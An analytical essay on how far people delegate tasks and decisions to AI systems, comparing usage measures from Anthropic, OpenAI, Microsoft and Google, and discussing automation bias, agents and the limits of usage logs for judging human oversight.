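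For the last case, imagine a manager at a city housing office who signs fifty AI-drafted decisions on rent support every day. Over an eight-hour day, the manager could spend almost ten minutes on each decision, which is enough for a serious review, or could sign all fifty in a minute. In either case, the AI company would have the fifty drafts and any changes the manager requested in the same tool. The signatures would probably be in the housing office's own software, and a signature would not prove that the manager had read the draft. It is hard to estimate from existing research how often managers read what they sign. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, evidence on automation bias in public administration emerged only recently, long after the first studies in aviation.

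Something similar happened without a chatbot at Cigna, a large US health insurer. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna algorithm flagged claims for tests or treatments that were not on an approved list for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

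If the documents are accurate, the doctors' signatures were not a meaningful check. The evidence came from Cigna's own spreadsheets and former employees, and an AI company's logs wouldn't include sources like these. The case also differs from the housing office because people at Cigna had written the list, so the judgment moved from the doctors who signed to the colleagues who designed the system. When a language model drafts a decision from a vague policy, it's possible that no one made the judgment.

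### Delegation that leaves people in control

One could reply that this is ordinary. Company owners leave purchasing to staff, and pilots leave level flight to autopilots, and no one concludes that they have lost control. An owner who approved every small purchase would run a worse company. Shaw and Nave likewise don't consider it inherently irrational to accept an AI's answer without scrutiny. They think it may even be best to defer to a statistically better system in many areas, such as risk assessment.

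The reply is right that we can't tell much about control from the amount of delegation alone. But delegation to staff and autopilots works because the person in charge can assess the results, take the work back and hold someone to account, and each of these can fail with AI.

A person can assess results without reading all of them. A shop owner who carefully rereads twenty randomly chosen refund decisions a week probably has more control than a manager who skims all fifty drafts. But the results must be ones a person can judge. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, contrasts mathematical proofs, which software can check, with open-ended research, where checking is slow and expensive. It also applies to AI agents the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. It describes as crucial establishing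 how many agents a person can oversee without becoming too tired or missing too many errors.

Taking work back requires, among other things, the right to withdraw it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which proposes a right for people to let AI agents use their online accounts, includes the ability to revoke access in its definition. Delegation that the user can't revoke begins to resemble a transfer of the account. But the right to withdraw work is of little use if no one can do the work anymore. If the purchasing manager retires in the fifth year and nobody else at the furniture company knows the sawmills, the owner can still turn off the software, but the company will soon run out of timber. Revocation also comes too late once an action has taken effect. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want stricter limits on actions such as executing a trade or sending an email than on drafting one.

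People who act for others may pursue their own aims, which economists call the principal-agent problem. An employer can fire a buyer who takes bribes, and knowing this gives the buyer a reason not to. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they warn that an agent with a badly specified objective can still do something its user never wanted. Firing an AI agent wouldn't deter the next one, so someone at the company has to be accountable for the agent's choices.

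Formal accountability for a decision can have little effect when few people use their right to appeal. At Cigna, a doctor's name appeared on each denial letter and patients could appeal, but the company estimated that only 5% would. One patient who persisted, himself a physician, got a $350 blood test covered after an outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

Most of the evidence on these conditions is in the customer's organization, where the AI company can't see it. Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't always clear how conversations on Claude.ai map onto changes in the real world. Even a company with full access to its own logs would have only part of the evidence on each point:

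| | What usage logs can show | What they lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who carries out the work | The text, code and tool calls that the model produced, and the user's contributions in the chat | Work that people did before or after the chat, and whether anyone used the result |
| Who chooses among the options | Who proposed the options, whether the user asked for a recommendation, and what the model recommended | Whether the user followed the recommendation, and what the customer's software did with it |
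| Who checks the result | Corrections, follow-up questions and requests for sources in the chat | Reading, testing and audits elsewhere, and whether a signature or a silence meant that someone had checked |
| Who could stop or reverse it | Interruptions and cancellations inside the AI company's product | Appeals, off switches in the customer's software, staff who can still do the work, and who answers for mistakes |

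## Automation and augmentation in Claude conversations

For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses a classifier to sort each conversation into one of five interaction types. It groups these types into automation, where Claude does the task with little input from the user, and augmentation, where Claude and the user work on it together. Anthropic has kept the same five types since its first report in February 2025, so the series is the closest thing to a long public record of task delegation.

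### The five interaction types

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, define the types roughly as follows. The examples are invented.

| Type | Group | What the user does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | Automation | Gives Claude a task, which it completes with minimal back-and-forth | "Translate these assembly instructions into German." |
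| Feedback loop | Automation | Has Claude do a task and gives it feedback as needed | A clerk asks for a spreadsheet formula and pastes back each error message until the formula works |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works through a task together with Claude | A designer and Claude write a catalogue page, and the designer rewrites part of every draft |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | "Why does oak have to be dried before we cut it?" |
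| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work | "Here is my supply contract. Have I missed anything?" |

In November 2025 about 3% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat product, fitted none of the five.

Some conversations fit more than one category. In one of Anthropic's examples of a feedback loop, a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. This could equally be classed as task iteration, since the user is revising a text with Claude over several turns. The choice affects the measured share of automation, because feedback loops count as automation and task iteration counts as augmentation. In February 2026, feedback loops made up about 12% of conversations and task iteration about a quarter, so many conversations could be borderline.

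Another classifier matches each conversation to an O*NET task, which is a full sentence written for human jobs. One task in a copy of the February 2026 data hosted on Hugging Face is to "answer customers' questions about products, prices, availability, or credit terms". With these matches, Anthropic can add up the tasks that belong to an occupation, or calculate the share of automation for a single task.

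Matching a conversation to a job task shows whose work it resembles, but the user may have a different job or none. Among the 4,704 sampled conversations from the United Arab Emirates, the classifier matched 64 to the task "assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class". Most of those users were presumably students rather than teachers delegating their work. The match also gives little indication of how much work was involved. As Appel and colleagues point out, debugging could mean a small fix to one function or a thorough reworking of a whole program.

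The type of interaction also depends on the task. Appel and colleagues found that tasks with many directive conversations tend to have words like "create", "develop" and "draft" in their names, while tasks where people iterate often have "edit", "rewrite" and "revise". If Claude's users started writing more new documents and editing fewer old ones, the automation share would probably rise, even if they were just as careful about what they let Claude decide.

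### The automation share from 2025 to 2026

| Report | Sample | Automation, Claude.ai | Augmentation, Claude.ai | Automation, API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025; 1 million conversations | 41% | 55% | – |
| March 2025 | March 2025 | 42% | 55% | – |
| September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025; 1 million conversations and 1 million API records | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
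| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026; 1 million conversations and 1 million API records | 44% | 53% | "decreased sharply" |

The Claude.ai percentages up to November 2025 come from Anthropic's summary of the series. Those for February 2026 come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes that reproduces the tables in the March report. Anthropic (2025) first included API traffic in September 2025.

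Press coverage of the first report gave different numbers, such as the 43% automation and 57% augmentation in eWeek's *Understanding AI’s Impact on the Economy*, probably because the percentages have different denominators. According to a copy of Anthropic's data documentation on the data platform Baselight, the automation share in its data files covers only conversations that fit one of the five types. The 41% and 55% in the table are shares of all conversations.

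Automation's share depends on whether conversations that were neither automation nor augmentation are counted. In the sample from the United Arab Emirates, 1,971 of the 4,704 conversations were automation, 2,588 were augmentation and 145 were neither. Automation was therefore 41.9% of all conversations but 43.2% of those classified as one or the other. Comparing the 43% from the first report with the 44% from February 2026 gives a rise of one percentage point, but the like-for-like rise was three.

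The largest change in the series is the automation share's jump to 49% in August 2025 and its partial decline by November. Most of this came from directive conversations, which rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Random sampling error can't explain this, because it is only about a tenth of a percentage point in a sample of a million conversations. But the labels could have changed without a matching change in people's behavior.

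Appel and colleagues suggest that new features in Claude.ai, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. They think the underlying trend is still towards automation, because the November figure was higher than at the start of the year. But they also changed the classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between August and November. They say switching models tends to have a modest effect, but a modest effect could explain the whole four-point decline. If about half of all conversations are augmentation, and the new model stopped mislabeling 8% of those as automation, the reported automation share would fall by that much.

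The results also depend on which week is sampled, since every report before June 2026 drew on a seven-day sample, according to Anthropic. An Anthropic slide deck dates the first sample to December 2024 and January 2025, so it presumably included New Year, when many people were off work. The February 2026 sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, and with winter break for students in some countries. In that sample, coursework made up 12% of conversations, down from 19% in November, and personal use made up 42%, up from 35%.

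For these reasons, a three-point rise over thirteen months is weak evidence of a trend. The automation share in Claude's chat product was probably a little higher in early 2026 than in early 2025, but we can't tell from the series whether it was still rising.

The API figures are harder to interpret. A conversation on Claude.ai can have many turns, but each API record is a single request and its answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Appel and colleagues explain that the requests arrive without data linking them to earlier ones. Directive conversations differ from task iteration largely in how much back-and-forth they contain, and a single exchange contains very little. Some of the gap between 75% and 45% may therefore come from how Anthropic divides usage into records.

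In March 2026 Anthropic reported that automation in API traffic had decreased sharply since November, while augmentation had increased slightly. If both statements are right, the share of records that fit none of the five types must have grown a lot. A plausible cause is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had come to make up a large share of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and the classifiers label each one separately. A single instruction to repair an online checkout might become fifty records. In most of them the "user" would be a program returning the contents of a file, so it would be hard to say how the user and Claude were collaborating.

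This explanation is an inference, but it fits the rest of the March report better than the idea that businesses were taking work back. Anthropic described coding as moving from collaborative chats to more automated API workflows. It also found that two kinds of automated work had each at least doubled their share of API traffic since November. These were sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and financial market monitoring, which included proposing specific investments.

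The published series ends there. In June 2026 Anthropic used the same definition of automation to compare survey respondents, but the main text of its report gave no overall share. A new figure would not be directly comparable with the earlier ones anyway, because Anthropic had replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and begun to combine ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, a product for longer agent tasks. The June release covered April and May 2026, according to the notes for a software package on CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistics language R. In mid-November, Anthropic's page for the Index still listed 26 June as its last update.

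### Interaction style and who decides

Augmentation is not necessarily a measure of human control, since none of the five definitions includes a final decision. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* nevertheless describes the 52% in the January report as conversations in which users reviewed Claude's output and made the final decisions. Appel and colleagues slightly encourage this reading by calling the shift towards augmentation more "human-in-the-loop".

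Suppose the purchasing manager at the furniture company writes, "I'm leaning towards the second offer. Is that sensible?" Claude replies that the third is better, and the manager orders from the third supplier. The classifier would probably label this validation because the manager asked for feedback, so it would count as augmentation even though Claude's judgment replaced the manager's. The bookcase translation, by contrast, counts as automation although it left Claude little to decide. The measure can therefore be wrong in both directions, and we have no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

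The automation share is a much better measure of who does the work than of who checks the result. When a user gives one instruction and leaves with a finished document, Claude has done most of the visible work. If the user complains about a mistake, the directive conversation becomes a feedback loop or task iteration. But a user who reads the whole document and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never opens it.

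The share of directive conversations is hard to compare over time. As models improve, users have fewer mistakes to correct, so more conversations end after one answer. The share could rise even if people were checking exactly as carefully as before. The automation share is a reasonable, if noisy, measure of task delegation in chat, but it is a poor measure of decision delegation because the five conversation types contain almost no information about who chose among the options or who could still reverse the result.

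### The economic primitives

In January 2026 Anthropic added five more measures, which it calls economic primitives. Some combine several questions about each conversation, and there are nine new classifiers in all.

To measure task complexity, one of the primitives, Claude estimates how long a competent professional would need without AI and how long the user needed with it, and judges whether the conversation covered more than one task. The average times on Claude.ai in November 2025 were 3.1 hours without AI and about 15 minutes with it. These estimates help distinguish making a small fix from rebuilding a whole program, which can both fall under the same O*NET task.

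The skills primitive includes the years of education someone would need to understand the user's prompt and Claude's response. Both averaged 12.2 years. It also includes whether the user could have done the task alone, which Claude judged to be true in 88% of conversations. The other 12% matter for control because people who can't do a task themselves generally find it harder to check the result or take the work back.

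A simpler primitive divides conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Another records whether Claude completed the task successfully. Claude judged that it had in 67% of conversations on Claude.ai and 49% of API records. Appel and colleagues think people on Claude.ai may do better because they can clarify what they want and correct mistakes as they go. Claude is rating its own work, so these percentages are not an independent measure of quality.

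The remaining primitive, AI autonomy, is the closest to decision delegation. Claude rates on a scale from 1 to 5 how far the user delegated decision-making to it. Appel and colleagues distinguish autonomy from automation with the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is high in automation but low in autonomy.

In practice, automation share and average autonomy can give conflicting results about delegation. API traffic was about three-quarters automation in November 2025, compared with less than half on Claude.ai, but people on Claude.ai gave Claude more autonomy on average. Businesses seem to use the API for many narrow tasks, such as sorting emails into fixed categories, where the instructions leave Claude few important decisions. Between November and February, augmentation on Claude.ai rose by one point, which suggests slightly less delegation, even though average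 autonomy also rose slightly, from 3.38 to 3.41.

The change in autonomy was too small to support a strong conclusion. With samples this large, a difference of a few hundredths of a point is statistically significant, as Business Data Solutions notes, but that rules out only sampling chance, not a small bias in how Claude rates different kinds of conversation. Anthropic tested the Claude.ai classifiers against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts, which it could read because users had submitted feedback on them. It tested the API classifiers on internal and synthetic data. Appel and colleagues claim only that the measures are directionally correct, and say that none is exact.

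The autonomy score also doesn't account for the stakes, because it describes only how much freedom Claude had within the conversation. In November, software requests and everyday personal requests each averaged about 3.5. Letting Claude choose the colors of a birthday invitation might get the same score as letting it choose how a payroll program handles overtime. The score is still a better starting point than the automation share, and in June 2026 Anthropic used it to compare its chat products with Claude Code.

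### Whether experienced users delegate less

One might expect people to hand over more as they get used to an AI system, as the purchasing manager does. In 2025 Anthropic itself suggested that automated use might be more typical of experienced users. Its March 2026 report found the opposite. It compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else:

| | Newer users | Long-standing users |
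| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Average AI autonomy (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.40 |
| Successful conversations | 66.7% | 73.1% |

Long-standing users made far fewer directive requests than newer users and spent more of their conversations iterating, learning and asking for feedback. But Claude rated both groups as giving it almost exactly the same amount of autonomy.

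Anthropic found that people who had been using Claude for longer were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. This could be because they brought easier tasks or used a better model. When Anthropic compared the two groups only within the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work.

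Easier tasks and better models don't explain the whole gap in success. The figures on directive requests are simple averages that don't adjust for either. A larger share of long-standing users' conversations were also about work (49% compared with 42%), which could account for some of their tendency to iterate.

A harder problem is survivorship bias. Anthropic can't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom mostly give orders and half of whom mostly iterate, and none of them change how they work. If 30 of the order-givers are disappointed and leave, but only 10 of the others do, order-givers shrink from half the group to a third. The remaining users will look as though they have learned to collaborate, and their conversations will probably also be more successful. Controlling for the task or the model can't fix this,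 because the people who left aren't in the data.

Early adopters may also have been different from the start. Many were programmers or had other technical uses in mind, while later users ask Claude more questions about sports scores and party food. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and calls learning from experience one intriguing explanation. Even if people do learn to iterate, some may now use an agent or the API for work they delegate completely, and the chat window for everything else.

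The difference between the groups affects the overall automation share, whatever its cause. The automation share, which combines directive conversations and feedback loops, is 49.8% for newer users and 41.5% for long-standing ones. If newer users went from 40% to 60% of all conversations, the overall share would rise by about 1.7 points even if nobody changed how they used Claude. That is more than half of the rise between the first sample and February 2026. Anthropic could separate the two effects by following the same accounts from month to month and publishing how many people in each group stopped using Claude.

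## Asking and doing in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

Anthropic's interaction types describe how a user and Claude work together over a whole conversation, while OpenAI's researchers label each ChatGPT message by what the user wants from it. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, introduced the labels Asking, Doing and Expressing, and OpenAI still uses them in Signals, its regular data series.

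### Three labels for a message

A message is Asking if the user wants information or advice, and Doing if the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. Expressing covers messages that seek neither, such as "What an awful day." cipherself reproduces the classifier's instructions in *openai classifier prompts*. Under these instructions, Doing applies only to output "created primarily by the model", such as a rewritten email or a project timeline. Examples of Asking include who was president after Lincoln and what to look for in a health plan.

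According to Grounding Page, the 2025 study sampled about 1.1 million conversations, all from consumer accounts. FlowingData's *What people use ChatGPT for* (2025) quotes OpenAI's summary, which classed 49% of messages as Asking, 40% as Doing and 11% as Expressing. Among work messages, 56% were Doing. Doing differs from Anthropic's automation category. Writing was the most common use at work, and UNU notes that two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied. Anthropic would probably count many of these exchanges as augmentation.

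Asking grew faster than Doing and reached 52% by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* gives a split of 52% Asking, 35% Doing and 14% Expressing, presumably for the same months.

HCAMag's *What employees really use AI for at work* also reports that work fell from 47% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. The researchers attributed this mainly to changes within each cohort of users, rather than to newcomers with different habits. But some people may have moved their work to an account that their employer paid for, which would take it out of the sample. ChatGPT's total traffic also very probably rose by more than about 74%, in which case the number of work messages grew even as their share fell (47 ÷ 27 ≈ 1.74).

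### What Signals adds

Signals extends the record to September 2026. For each month since July 2024, OpenAI uses the same prompts as in the 2025 study to classify a million messages from adults' consumer accounts. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the files exclude business accounts, people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their data, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

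| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

These figures can't be reliably joined to the ones from 2025, because the samples evidently differ even though the prompts are the same. The original study put work at 47% in June 2024, while Signals puts it at 51.6% a month later. Joining the two series would show work recovering from 27% in June 2025 to 32% in September 2026, but some or all of that rise could come from the change of sample.

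Programming may have fallen in ChatGPT because people moved that work to other AI tools. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) suggests that Codex is drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for business use within OpenAI.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) added data on 165 work activities from O*NET in nearly 100 countries. Work use is becoming less concentrated in the most common activities. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that the top ten fell from 56.0% to 51.1% of work messages between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, on average across 74 countries. In the US, "making decisions and solving problems" was the most common activity in the first quarter of 2026, at 21.6% of work messages, compared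 with 15.6% for thinking creatively. Advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

The category behind the 21.6% is one of O*NET's broad headings for human work, and it combines making decisions with solving problems. It could include a technician who asks why a boiler keeps losing pressure, a manager who asks for the arguments on both sides of a decision, and another who only wants to be told what to do. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many decisions Americans hand to ChatGPT.

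OpenAI has described the balance between Asking and Doing in different ways. *AI at Work* summed up workplace use as "more ask than task", although the 2025 study had found that Doing made up more than half of work messages. In August 2026, *From asking to doing* said that AI was moving from something people ask to something they put to work. Its evidence was that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. This compares two settings in the same period, so it can't establish a trend.

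As work makes up a smaller share of messages, Doing's overall share should fall. If Doing were always 56% of work messages and 28% of other messages, it would drop from 42% to 37% of all messages as work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. This would happen without anyone changing what they ask for at work or at home.

Anyone can download *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), and reuse it with attribution. Its 24 spreadsheets break usage down by categories including topic, country, age group, subscription plan and US state. OpenAI warns in its *Data Dictionary* that the breakdowns based on few messages vary more. OpenAI also publishes the full classifier prompts, so a researcher can apply the same labels to a public dataset such as WildChat.

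The spreadsheets contain only percentages, not messages or data on individual users. An outside researcher can find what share of work use in Germany concerns decisions and compare it with German employment statistics, but can't check how many of those users wanted a recommendation, because that would require running a new classifier on the messages. No one outside OpenAI can follow the same users from month to month to see whether their questions change.

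### Whether more Asking means less delegation

Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. In a passage that DESIblitz quotes, they write that people at work value it as "an adviser or research assistant", not just as a tool that does their tasks. David Deming, a co-author, discusses this in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, in the newsletter forklightning. Economists had mostly compared what AI can do with lists of job tasks to see which occupations were exposed. Deming argues that actual use is much broader, because people use ChatGPT to get tasks done faster but also treat it as a guide or mentor, which doesn't fit well into a list of tasks.

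Asking is worth counting separately when studying the economy. If a doctor makes a better diagnosis after asking a question, the benefit could be far greater than that of a typed letter, but a study that counted only completed tasks would miss it.

However, the scheme can make an increase in delegation look like a decrease. When the purchasing manager at the furniture company asks for a table of three offers, the message counts as Doing. A year later, the manager asks which offer is best and accepts the answer, and that message counts as Asking. The manager has delegated more of the decision, but the statistics show a shift from giving ChatGPT tasks to asking it for advice. In the third year, the company's software sends the offers through the API, and the purchasing no longer appears in the ChatGPT statistics.

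A fair reply is that advice isn't a decision. Most questions about history or arithmetic involve no choice that anyone could delegate. Someone who learns what to look for in a health plan may choose better and more independently than someone who picks the plan with the most attractive brochure.

The term "decision support" implies that the user still makes the decision, but the classifier labels messages without any information about what the user did afterwards. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines Asking more modestly, as seeking information or clarification. Under that definition, Asking could increase whether people delegate more decisions, fewer, or the same number.

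OpenAI could make the Asking label more informative by dividing it. Requests for a fact, an explanation, a list of options and a recommendation all count as Asking, but they leave different amounts for the user to decide. With separate percentages, readers could see whether people were moving from asking what to consider to asking which option to pick, though not how many followed the recommendations.

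### The user's goal and the AI's action

*Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft, labels the two sides of a conversation separately. The user goal is the work activity the user is trying to accomplish, and the AI action is the activity the AI performs.

Suppose a carpenter at the furniture company asks Copilot why the bandsaw keeps drifting. The carpenter's goal is to repair equipment. Copilot can't touch the saw, so its action is to diagnose the problem and give advice. If the carpenter then asks for a memo about the repair, the goal and the action are both writing. OpenAI's scheme also separates these two requests, but it doesn't record that the first one led to a repair.

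Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, applied the method to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace assistant that can draw on a company's files, emails and meeting transcripts. They sampled 105,000 conversations from one week in February 2026. They excluded schools and universities, data that Microsoft must keep within the EU, and the use of Copilot directly in a document or inbox, such as summarizing an email thread in Outlook. Software matched each side of each conversation to O*NET's list of 332 mid-level work activities. It found an average of 1.7 activities in the user's goals and 3.3 in Copilot's actions, perhaps because Copilot can explain, advise and draft in one answer.

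Making decisions and solving problems was among the most common user goals, as it was in the ChatGPT data. Together with getting information, it made up more than a quarter of user goals, compared with 6% of work in the labor market as a whole. Copilot's actions consisted much more of advising, assisting and providing information. Counts and colleagues conclude that Copilot generally assists people with their own goals.

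That conclusion has the same weakness as OpenAI's reading of Asking. If the user's goal is a decision and Copilot's action is advice, the labels are the same whether the user considers the advice or simply adopts it. But the pair of labels would make it easier to look for delegated decisions. Microsoft could select the conversations with both labels and count how often Copilot recommended a single option. The paper mainly compares how common each activity is among user goals and among AI actions, which doesn't show which goals and actions occurred together.

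The distinction also gets lost in Microsoft's AI applicability score, which estimates how relevant AI is to a type of work. For each group of activities i, such as the activities in a job family, the score for user goals is

Σⱼ cⱼ × sⱼ × wᵢⱼ,

where j runs over the activities in the group that make up at least 0.05% of the sample. The completion rate cⱼ is the share of cases in which the conversation fully completed the activity. The scope sⱼ is the share of conversations that covered at least a moderate part of it, and wᵢⱼ is the activity's weight within the group. Counts and colleagues calculate the same score for Copilot's actions and then average the two.

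Because the score averages user goals and AI actions, a job family with 0.8 for user goals and 0.4 for AI actions gets the same 0.6 as one with the numbers reversed. AI mostly helps people do their work in the first job family, and mostly performs the kind of work they do in the second. The two separate numbers are therefore more useful than the average for studying delegation. Computer and mathematical jobs had the highest average, at 0.64.

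Counts and colleagues also looked at how use changed between June and September 2025, in a separate sample of 5.3 million prompts. Requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of prompts, while requests to edit or polish text rose from less than 22% to 28.5%. They interpret this as people moving beyond search and using Copilot as a collaborator, though they note that the number of information requests may not have fallen, even though their share did. So the share of questions fell among workplace users of Copilot shortly after it had risen among consumer users of ChatGPT. The labels and the users differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to argue that people naturally ask more as they get used to AI.

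### Why Google finds so little automation

Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analyzed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. They came from the Gemini app, Google's AI Mode for search, and the unpaid part of the Gemini API. Together with the samples from OpenAI and Microsoft, they cover very different parts of AI use:

| | ChatGPT (Signals) | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Gemini (ATLAS) |
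| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 1 million messages a month | 105,000 conversations | 14.65 million interactions |
| Share for work | 32% in September 2026 | 82–89% | 14%, not counting the API |
| Main exclusions | Business accounts, Codex | Use within documents and inboxes, EU-restricted data, education | Paid API, Google Workspace, the coding product Antigravity |

Google describes AI use at work as broad but shallow. Iscenko and colleagues found Gemini use in occupations that account for 88% of US employment, but in the median occupation with any use, people brought only 21% of the occupation's tasks to Gemini. "Shallow" refers to the number of different tasks, not to how much of the work people hand over. A task counts once at least 25 users worldwide have brought it to Gemini, so heavier use of Gemini for tasks already counted would not change the 21%.

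Fewer than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses and creative design, were attempts to automate a task from end to end. This is the closest figure to a measure of task delegation. In the other conversations, people mostly wanted part of a draft, a review of existing work, ideas or information. Axios' *Google* (2026) notes that earlier research from Anthropic reported a higher level of automation. Anthropic's automation share was about 44% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026.

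Different definitions could explain much of this gap. Suppose a marketing assistant asks for a catalogue paragraph about a new bookcase and ends the conversation after the first answer. Anthropic would probably label the conversation directive and count it as automation, and OpenAI would label the message Doing. Google might well label it partial drafting, because the paragraph is only part of the catalogue. The same request could therefore raise Anthropic's automation share and lower Google's.

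The figure of fewer than 10% for attempts at full automation also covers only non-routine cognitive tasks, which make up almost 65% of Gemini's work-related interactions. The rest include routine tasks, the kind that earlier waves of computerization replaced most readily, so the automation share for all work could be higher.

Iscenko and colleagues report no evidence that AI is about to cause massive automation of white-collar work. They call this an early result and their labels for intent a first attempt. A company that wanted to automate its refunds or purchasing would probably use the paid API or a business product. ATLAS can't classify the content of either, so finding little automation in the remaining data is weak evidence about automation in the economy.

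More than 86% of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode were unrelated to work, but some of them concerned serious decisions. People asked about government services and civic obligations almost twenty times as much as the time they spend on them would suggest. Nearly half of the conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside office hours. Someone who asks at eleven at night whether to accept an insurer's settlement may have no lawyer to call before the offer expires. ATLAS can count this as a conversation about a legal matter, but the automation figure doesn't include it.

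## Work handed to agents: task length, autonomy and supervision

The published figures for ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini count messages, prompts or conversations. These counts work reasonably well when a user types something, reads the answer and types again, but badly for agents.

Suppose the furniture company's web manager asks an agent at 9:00 to move 1,200 product pages to new shop software, which takes two hours. At 9:30 the manager starts a second agent, which tests the checkout for an hour, and at 10:00 a third, which finishes the spring newsletter in half an hour. The log now contains three conversations, the same number it would contain if the manager had asked three spelling questions.

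Johnston and colleagues, who studied OpenAI's agent Codex, expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread. OpenAI and Anthropic have started to publish other units:

| Unit | What it measures | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens | Text and code that the model generates | Perhaps 500,000 |
| Estimated human time | A model's estimate of how long an experienced person would need without AI | Perhaps a working week for the product pages |
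| Running time | How long the agents work, added up across agents | 3.5 hours |
| Agents run at once | The largest number of agents working for one user at the same moment | 3 |
| Autonomy score | A model's rating of how far the user left decisions to the AI | Perhaps 3 out of 5 |

Several of these figures count turns, where a turn is one instruction from the user and everything the AI does before it stops. There is no sharp distinction between chatbots and agents. In early June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool.

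### Codex in three populations

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a tool for programmers, and people now also use it for documents, spreadsheets and email. Its weekly users more than quintupled between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Johnston and colleagues compared users on personal plans, users on business plans, and OpenAI's own staff.

| In the weeks before 11 June 2026 | Individual users | Organizational users | OpenAI staff |
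| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Each token share is a percentage of all the tokens the group generated in Codex and ChatGPT combined. Only a tiny minority of individual users used Codex, but it accounted for 16.5% of the group's tokens. The average Codex user in this group must have generated at least about twenty times as many tokens in Codex as the average individual user did in ChatGPT. Much of this gap arises because an agent writes plans, code and tests, and often several failed attempts, where a chatbot might write one answer. So the 16.5% doesn't mean that individuals had handed a sixth of their AI-assisted work to agents.

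Codex's measured share also depends on the choice of average. Codex generated 88.3% of all tokens for engineers with organizational accounts, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. For legal staff, the two figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. If nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT and one generates 91,000 in Codex, Codex has 91% of the tokens, but its share for the average engineer is 10%. The share of all tokens measures how much of the total output comes from Codex, while the average engineer's share is closer to a measure of how many people have changed the way they work.

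OpenAI's staff are unusual because they know the models well, can use them without limits, and work for a company that ran training sessions to spread Codex. Their figures still show how quickly a department can change. Codex's share of output tokens in OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April, then to about 75% within a month. A company that published statistics twice a year could miss most of a change like this.

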